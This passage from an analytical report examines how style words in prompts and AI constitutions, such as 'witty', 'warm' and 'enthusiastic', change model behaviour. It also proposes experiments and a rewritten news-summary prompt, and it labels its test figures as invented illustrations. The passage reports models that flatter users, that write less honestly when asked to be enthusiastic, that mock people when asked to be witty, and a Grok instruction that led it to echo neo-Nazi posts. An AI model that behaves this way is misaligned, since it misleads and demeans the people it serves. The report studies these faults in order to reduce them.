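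Gur-Arieh and colleagues use Bell's term "descriptive masquerade" to explain why this can mislead people. The term refers to a thick concept that passes as a pure description and so hides a value judgement. Bell's example is "obesity", which people often treat as a neutral medical word although it also carries judgements about discipline and worth. Similarly, a model's ranking of applicants can look like a measurement when it depends on a choice of values.

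Gur-Arieh and colleagues extend the argument to constitutional training. Words such as "harmful" and "biased" have to be broad enough to cover many situations, so the model has to choose between reasonable interpretations. They cite tests in which models acting as judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. They think this reflects real moral disagreement rather than an inconsistency to fix. They argue that full agreement among the judges could be worse, because it would hide the fact that anyone had made a choice.

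Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models do this or how much harm it causes. It is also mainly about how models interpret words, whereas a style instruction changes how they write. Still, descriptive masquerade is a useful idea for some style words. "Professional" can look like a neutral description of tone while favouring the manners of one class or country. A company that asks for professional replies may not notice that it has chosen those manners.

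The idea of a masquerade is less helpful for "witty" or "enthusiastic". In a masquerade, the hidden evaluation is part of the concept, but harassment and dishonesty aren't part of being witty or enthusiastic. These style words can have hidden side effects, which we discover by testing the model rather than analysing the words.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The main gap in the evidence is that researchers have rarely measured harm and the requested style together while changing how they ask for the style. An experiment could do this with "witty", "warm" and "enthusiastic", using several current models and ordinary topics. For wit, it would need at least these prompts:

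- a plain prompt with no style instruction
- a request for moderately witty text
- the same request with an instruction to be considerate towards everyone mentioned
- a description of the manner without the word, such as "use brief wordplay and unexpected comparisons"
- two requests to write as a witty person, one known for kindness and the other for cruelty

People who didn't know which prompt had produced each text would rate how witty it was. Others would count insults in the text. For "enthusiastic", they would count false claims instead. For each prompt $p$, the researchers could then calculate two differences from the plain prompt:

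$$\Delta Q(p) = Q(p) - Q(p_0), \qquad \Delta H(p) = H(p) - H(p_0)$$

$Q$ is the average rating for the requested quality, $H$ is the average amount of harm per text, and $p_0$ is the plain prompt. Suppose the word "witty" raises wit by 40 points and adds one insult per text. If also asking the model to be considerate leaves a gain of 38 points and cuts the added insults to 0.1, the harm could be separated from the wit. If the gain in wit falls to 4 points along with the insults, the request for consideration has mostly made the text less witty. That would fit the outlook explanation, but the model could also lack the skill to write kind jokes. Professional comedy writers could attempt the same tasks to show whether kind and equally witty answers were possible.

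To test whether the model has inferred a character, the researchers would follow each witty text with a request for plain advice on an unrelated subject. If the advice became more callous after the word "witty" and after the cruel persona, but not after the kind one, the model would seem to be carrying over a character, since a simple association between jokes and insults should have little effect on plain advice. They would have to repeat the test with the witty text removed but the style instruction left in place, because the model might otherwise just be copying its own insults.

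A second part would fine-tune copies of the tested model. One model would rewrite the same set of replies in three tones (plain, kind and witty, and cruel and witty), and the researchers would train a separate copy on each version. The copy trained on plain replies would show how much damage the training alone does. If the copy trained on kind wit stayed kind when people later asked it to be witty, and readers found it as funny as the others, the link between wit and cruelty would be a habit that training can change.

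Researchers who also looked inside the models would have to check whether a pattern they found represented the witty manner or only the word "witty". Liga and colleagues found that a set of features in Llama 3.2 1B that seemed to respond to moral content responded mostly to the word "morally". The features' average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced that word with "typically", and it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts when they changed those prompts to end in "morally". Researchers could test a supposed pattern for wit in the same way, using witty text without the word "witty" and dull text with it.

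## How should constitutions and style guides use such words?

Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates these explanations, and companies have to write their prompts in the meantime. They can choose better wording without settling whether wit and unkindness are inseparable, by testing how their own model responds to several ways of asking for a style.

### What do current documents ask for?

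The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is 84 pages long (Sibarium, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, 2026). It is full of evaluative words but defines few of them. Anthropic uses "good", "wise" and "ethical" to mean whatever people ordinarily mean by those words. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that a model can handle new situations better if it understands why its developers want something. A model can apply a strict rule badly in a situation that nobody foresaw, but strict rules are more predictable and easier to test, so Anthropic keeps a few for the most dangerous requests.

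According to the constitution, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional subject, even when this did the person no good, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The persona explanation raises the same concern about style words as this example does about narrow rules.

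Anthropic explains a few words that also appear in style guides. It wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. xAI gave no such explanation for its instruction to "keep it engaging". Anthropic also expects Claude to change its tone or play a character when asked while keeping its own values, as an actor does. This assumes that manner can change without changing values, at least in a well-trained model.

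OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Until recently it contained much more advice on style. In a section of the October 2025 version headed "Be warm", OpenAI (2025) asked for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit". It qualified nearly every style word and gave examples to show what the words meant. In one, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. The approved reply agrees that this feels harsh and asks how to make the time indoors more bearable. OpenAI rejected a reply that lectured the teenager, and also a chummy one that suggested sneaking out of the window next time. It evidently foresaw that a model trying to be warm might endorse bad behaviour.

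The section on professionalism included a practical test of whether the user could show the reply to a co-worker, teacher or doctor. It also called for the model to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, which is nearly the opposite of the "closest and most supportive friend" prompt that made Llama so much less accurate.

OpenAI gave these sections its lowest level of authority, so a user could override them implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate was enough to override the guideline against swearing. This is sensible for swearing, but it creates a problem for any style guide that puts limits alongside its style words. If "don't humiliate people" is only part of the advice on humour, a user who asks for edgier humour may seem to be cancelling that limit too. A company that wants the limit to hold should write it as a separate instruction with more authority.

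In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants the model to use judgment where its instructions don't cover a case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to people's preferences. The model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't guess that a user wants a particular slant. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects the rule against guessing with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

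The change removes many loaded words from the document, but users and developers will keep using them in prompts. The model also has to work out what people prefer, and people's preferences were part of why ChatGPT learned to flatter them. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether models follow the instruction to be objective. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the new document.

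Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI cut too much. "Love humanity" and "be curious" used to have their own sections, and he thinks it was a mistake to downplay them as "mere stylistic preferences". He has a point, since loving humanity is clearly more than a tone of voice. A reader who thinks "kind" is partly evaluative should be suspicious of classifying it as style. But the new value of care partly overlaps with the deleted sections, and no one has published a comparison of models trained with and without them. Removing them may have made little difference to how the models behave.

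Personality menus give users far less explanation. In late 2025, ChatGPT's menu described its Quirky personality as "playful and imaginative" and its Cynical one as "critical and sarcastic", although their system prompts were longer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users can choose a base style and then adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. Grouping warmth with emoji makes both seem decorative, which may be nearly true of mild warmth but not of extreme warmth.

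### Do general or specific principles work better?

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how short a constitution can be. They trained models with feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power, though the principle didn't mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

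A style guide can use both specific rules and general explanations. If a company already knows that "witty" makes its model mock people, the obvious remedy is a specific line about mockery. A general explanation of what the humour is for may prevent faults that nobody has noticed yet. But the experiment was about harm rather than style, and the models are now old.

Adding principles also creates more chances for them to conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts by writing scenarios that required a choice between two legitimate values and giving them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers found that this disagreement was a good predictor of problems in the written guidance,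 such as two principles that contradict each other or one that can be read in several ways.

"Be warm" and "be honest" can conflict when someone shares a bad poem and hopes for praise. A company could test its own drafts by giving the same wording to several models and looking at the requests on which they disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because the models might all have learned the same bad association.

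People also differ over what a written principle requires. OpenAI had a model rank answers by how well they followed the Model Spec and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the model mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories, at least two of which a news assistant will handle every day.

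### Six ways to ask for a style

Suppose a developer wants enthusiastic articles about science but has read that the word "enthusiastic" made Llama 3's articles seem less honest. The developer could try at least six things.

| Option | What the developer might use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | "Write an energetic article" | The new word has associations too |
| Description | "Open with the most surprising finding, and use short sentences and active verbs" | The model may follow the list and miss the point |
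| Limit | "Write an enthusiastic article, but don't overstate the findings" | The style may become weaker |
| Situation | "Be enthusiastic about confirmed discoveries and sober about early results" | The model has to recognise the situation |
| Training examples | Articles that are both enthusiastic and accurate | The developer needs to be able to train the model |
| Purpose | "Readers should come away excited by what the telescope really found" | The results are less predictable |

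Substituting a near-synonym takes the least effort and can make a great difference, as "imaginative" and "humorous" did in Llama 3's writing, but its effects are hard to predict. It can also leave the article accurate but dull, so the developer has to check for the intended style as well as for the harm. An automatic check may not be enough. Jones and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge might rate dishonest text as enthusiastic, rewarding the fault the developer is trying to remove.

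Describing a style's features lets anyone check whether they are there. But this popular advice is still untested, and a model may follow the description mechanically and put one pun in every answer. The description could also suggest the same cruel comedian as the word "witty".

There is better evidence for adding a limit, at least for warmth. Asking models to be firm as well as warm made them less sycophantic without making them colder. The limit "without being offensive" had mixed results for jokes, and a limit can weaken the style. Still, a developer can quickly add a limit and remove it if it doesn't help.

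Varying the tone by situation can avoid some of that loss, because the restraint doesn't apply everywhere. Shi and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for warmth in emotional matters and directness in factual ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored highest of all their prompts on general knowledge and within about a point of the plain prompt in maths. Asking for warmth everywhere cut the general-knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%.

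However, the model sometimes applied the instruction not to add unnecessary warmth too strictly, and its replies to people who needed support got worse. Training had a similar drawback. Models that Shi and colleagues trained on ShareGPT replies with a fitted tone scored between 3.2 and 3.4 on a test of counselling replies, while models trained on uniformly warm replies scored between 4.0 and 4.5. Models trained on the original replies scored slightly lower than those trained on the fitted tone, so much of the gap came from the lack of warm training replies rather than from fitting the tone. The gap still matters for a company whose users often want comfort. Models trained on the fitted tone did better on other tests, particularly for honesty.

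A model that adapts its tone to the situation also has to respond to the right features of it. Under OpenAI's earlier guidance, a user who typed "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back, which is harmless. Grok's instructions told it to reflect the tone and context of posts, some of which came from neo-Nazis. A prompt can avoid this by naming the features that should change the tone, such as whether a story involves a death, and excluding the opinions of whoever is asking.

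Training on good examples could change the association itself. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on good traits but left out every example about health and science, the model still did better on tests of health advice. If kind wit spread similarly, the developer wouldn't have to think of every subject in advance. But bad habits can spread too, as they did when OpenAI rewarded a nerdy manner. Most people who write prompts also can't retrain the model.

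Examples are most useful when they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several principles each lead to the same answer, so the examples give little help when principles conflict. Jokes about cheese would have the same weakness as examples of kind wit, because being funny about cheese rarely conflicts with being kind. To teach kind wit, the developer would need stories where a cruel joke is tempting, such as a politician's embarrassing fall, along with a kinder joke that is just as funny.

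Explaining an instruction's purpose takes almost no effort and can cover cases that no list mentions. But in 2025, OpenAI argued that it's impractical for a model to work everything out from high-level principles each time, and that trying to do so makes its behaviour less predictable. That was one reason OpenAI had detailed defaults, many of which it has since retired. More capable models may need fewer defaults, but companies still need to know roughly how the models they use will behave.

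Someone also has to decide what an open word means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguous words, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with a fuzzy boundary. "Edgy" is arguably both, since it doesn't specify which norm to strain or how far. They acknowledge that openness can be useful, and cite evidence that drivers slow down and pay more attention when a street has fewer signs and markings. A journalist with a vague brief may be similarly careful and ask the editor, but a chatbot will usually pick an interpretation and write. The company can make the decision itself by saying which norm it has in mind.

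### What would the two sides of the separability debate recommend?

Hare would recommend describing the wanted features. If wit is a set of features plus an attitude towards them, the developer can ask for the features and leave out the attitude. Blackburn would probably agree, and would add that the developer should state the wanted attitude separately. Elstein and Hurka would expect a bare description to cover too much. They would also want the developer to tell the model which goods matter and how to weigh them, for example that a reader's amusement doesn't justify a bereaved family's distress.

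Opponents of separability, such as McDowell and Dancy, would doubt that any of this captures what the word means. They might choose a different word whose whole outlook they could accept, such as "good-humoured" instead of "edgy". Or they might keep "witty" and show the model how a witty and considerate person handles a range of cases, and why, so that it learns what such a person values in a good joke. They would be less hopeful about simply adding "but be kind", because this adds a second outlook without showing how to reconcile it with the first.

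In practice, Elstein and Hurka's weights and McDowell's reasons would both appear in a style guide as an explanation of what the humour is for. Hare would disagree with all three, because he would expect a list of neutral features to be enough.

A list might fail in cases its writers did not foresee. Suppose a news company allows "dry remarks, wordplay and unexpected comparisons" but no jokes about death or injury. When a factory closes and 3,000 people lose their jobs, the list permits a pun on redundancy because nobody has died or been injured. The company then bans jokes about people losing their jobs. Later, an executive loses his job after boasting that he was irreplaceable. Most readers would think a joke about this fair, but the list now forbids it.

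If the shapelessness thesis is true, the company could keep adding rules forever and they would still fail in some new cases. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the fair jokes share a descriptive pattern, but it may be too complex for anyone to write down. Either way, a style guide of reasonable length needs something besides the list. A list can still be useful because it settles the common cases and makes mistakes easier to spot.

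### Rewriting "be witty, bold and a little edgy"

A company whose assistant writes short news summaries might put "Be witty, bold and a little edgy" in its system prompt. The first step in improving this prompt is to ask what the company wanted from each word.

"Witty" was probably meant to bring quickness and some humour, but the instruction doesn't specify who or what to joke about, and the easiest target in a news story is often someone who is suffering. "Bold" could lead to good journalism that states an unwelcome conclusion plainly, or to claims that go beyond the evidence. The company may have chosen "edgy" to reduce the deference that reporters sometimes show to powerful people, but the model could just as easily start mocking minorities.

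The new prompt might read:

> Write short, lively summaries. In a light story, you may include one dry remark or unexpected comparison, aimed at a decision, an institution or the absurdity of the situation. Don't joke about victims, private individuals, or anyone's race, religion, sex, disability or looks. If the story involves death or serious injury, write it seriously, without jokes. When the evidence supports a conclusion, put it first, even if powerful people won't like it, and make clear how certain it is. Our readers want the facts without stuffiness. If a joke would obscure a fact or add to someone's misery, leave it out.

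This combines four of the six options. It describes the features, sets limits, changes the tone for grave stories and ends with the purpose. The last sentence is for cases like the factory closure, which the earlier ones don't cover. "Light", "lively" and "misery" still require judgment, but the company has now made the most important choices itself. The tradeoff is that anyone who did want the assistant to shock people will find the new version tame.

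### How could the company test it?

The rewrite looks safer, but many prompts that looked safer have gone wrong. To test it, the company could run three versions of the system prompt on the same stories: one with no style instruction, one with the old wording and one with the new. Everything else, including any limit on length, should stay the same. The stories should be a random sample of what users ask about, plus a set of difficult ones (disasters, crimes, elections) whose results the company reports separately.

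The version without a style instruction is essential, because comparing two styles can't show how either one affects the model. In Shah and colleagues' study of agreeable characters, comparing only nice personas with nasty ones would have missed two opposite effects. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users less often when it had a persona, while Gemma 3 1B agreed more often, with 37% of opinions without a persona and an average of 59% with one.

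The company should then measure the absolute rate of harm and run a paired comparison of style. To measure harm, raters read one summary at a time, without knowing which prompt produced it, and decide whether it contains a remark that demeans a person or group. Separately, they check it for claims that the original story doesn't support. In the paired comparison, raters see the old and new summaries of the same story and choose the wittier one, or "no difference." Paired comparisons are good at detecting small differences in style, but they can't show how often summaries contain demeaning remarks or unsupported claims.

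If there are too many summaries for people to read, a model could rate some of them after people have checked its standards. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. It writes sample responses, has people label them as compliant or not, and checks whether grading with each prompt's scoring guide produces the same labels. When the labels differ, someone reviews the case to see whether the guide, the grading model or the human label was wrong. The news company could do this with a few hundred summaries, including some that are witty and harmless, to make sure the grader doesn't mark summaries down just for joking.

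### How many summaries would the test need?

The following numbers are an illustration, not results. Suppose that 10% of summaries with the old wording contain a demeaning remark, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 5%. A standard formula gives the number of summaries needed for each wording:

$$n = \frac{\left( z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)} \right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

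Here $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_2 = 0.05$ are the two rates, and $\bar{p} = 0.075$ is their average. The value $z_{\alpha} = 1.96$ corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that if the two wordings were equally harmful, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ corresponds to 80% power, meaning that if the rate really fell from 10% to 5%, the test would detect it 80% of the time. Putting in the numbers:

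$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.3725 + 0.84 \times 0.3708)^2}{0.05^2} \approx \frac{1.086}{0.0025} \approx 435$$

With 435 summaries for each of the three wordings, the total is 1,305. The company should use 435 different stories rather than, say, 43 stories ten times each, because summaries of the same story tend to share faults. The formula treats the groups of summaries as unrelated, but each wording gets the same stories, so an analysis that compares the wordings story by story would usually need somewhat fewer summaries.

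The number of summaries needed to compare two wordings depends heavily on how common the harm is. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 summaries per wording, but detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. A company therefore learns very little if it tries a prompt on twenty stories and sees nothing wrong.

Suppose the test came out like this (again, the figures are invented):

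| Wording | Summaries | With a demeaning remark | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 435 | 9 | 2.1% |
| "Witty, bold and a little edgy" | 435 | 44 | 10.1% |
| New wording | 435 | 22 | 5.1% |

The new wording has halved the rate. The difference of 5 points is too large to put down to chance, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 8.6 points. Compared with the control, the old wording added 8 points to the rate and the new one still adds 3, so the company might check those 22 summaries to see which sentence of the prompt allowed them.

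Now suppose that raters found the old version wittier for 190 stories, the new version wittier for 170, and no difference for the other 75. A gap of 20 could easily be chance, so the company would have removed much of the harm without a clear loss of wit. If the old version had won 300 to 60, the new prompt would mostly have made the assistant duller, and the company would have to decide whether to accept that loss. It would do better to set a limit on the loss before seeing the results.

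The rewrite changes several things at once, so this test can't show which change helped. A fourth version that keeps the old words and adds only the limits from the new prompt would show whether the company needed to drop "witty" and "edgy". This would require another 435 summaries, but it is probably the most useful extra test, since a short limit is much easier to maintain than a long description.

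Very rare harms need a different approach. If none of the 435 summaries praised a dictator, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or nearly 7,000 in a million summaries. To find such faults, the company would have to deliberately test the assistant with hostile users and difficult stories, and keep monitoring it after release. It would also have to repeat the main test whenever it changed models, because the new model may have learned different associations with the same words.
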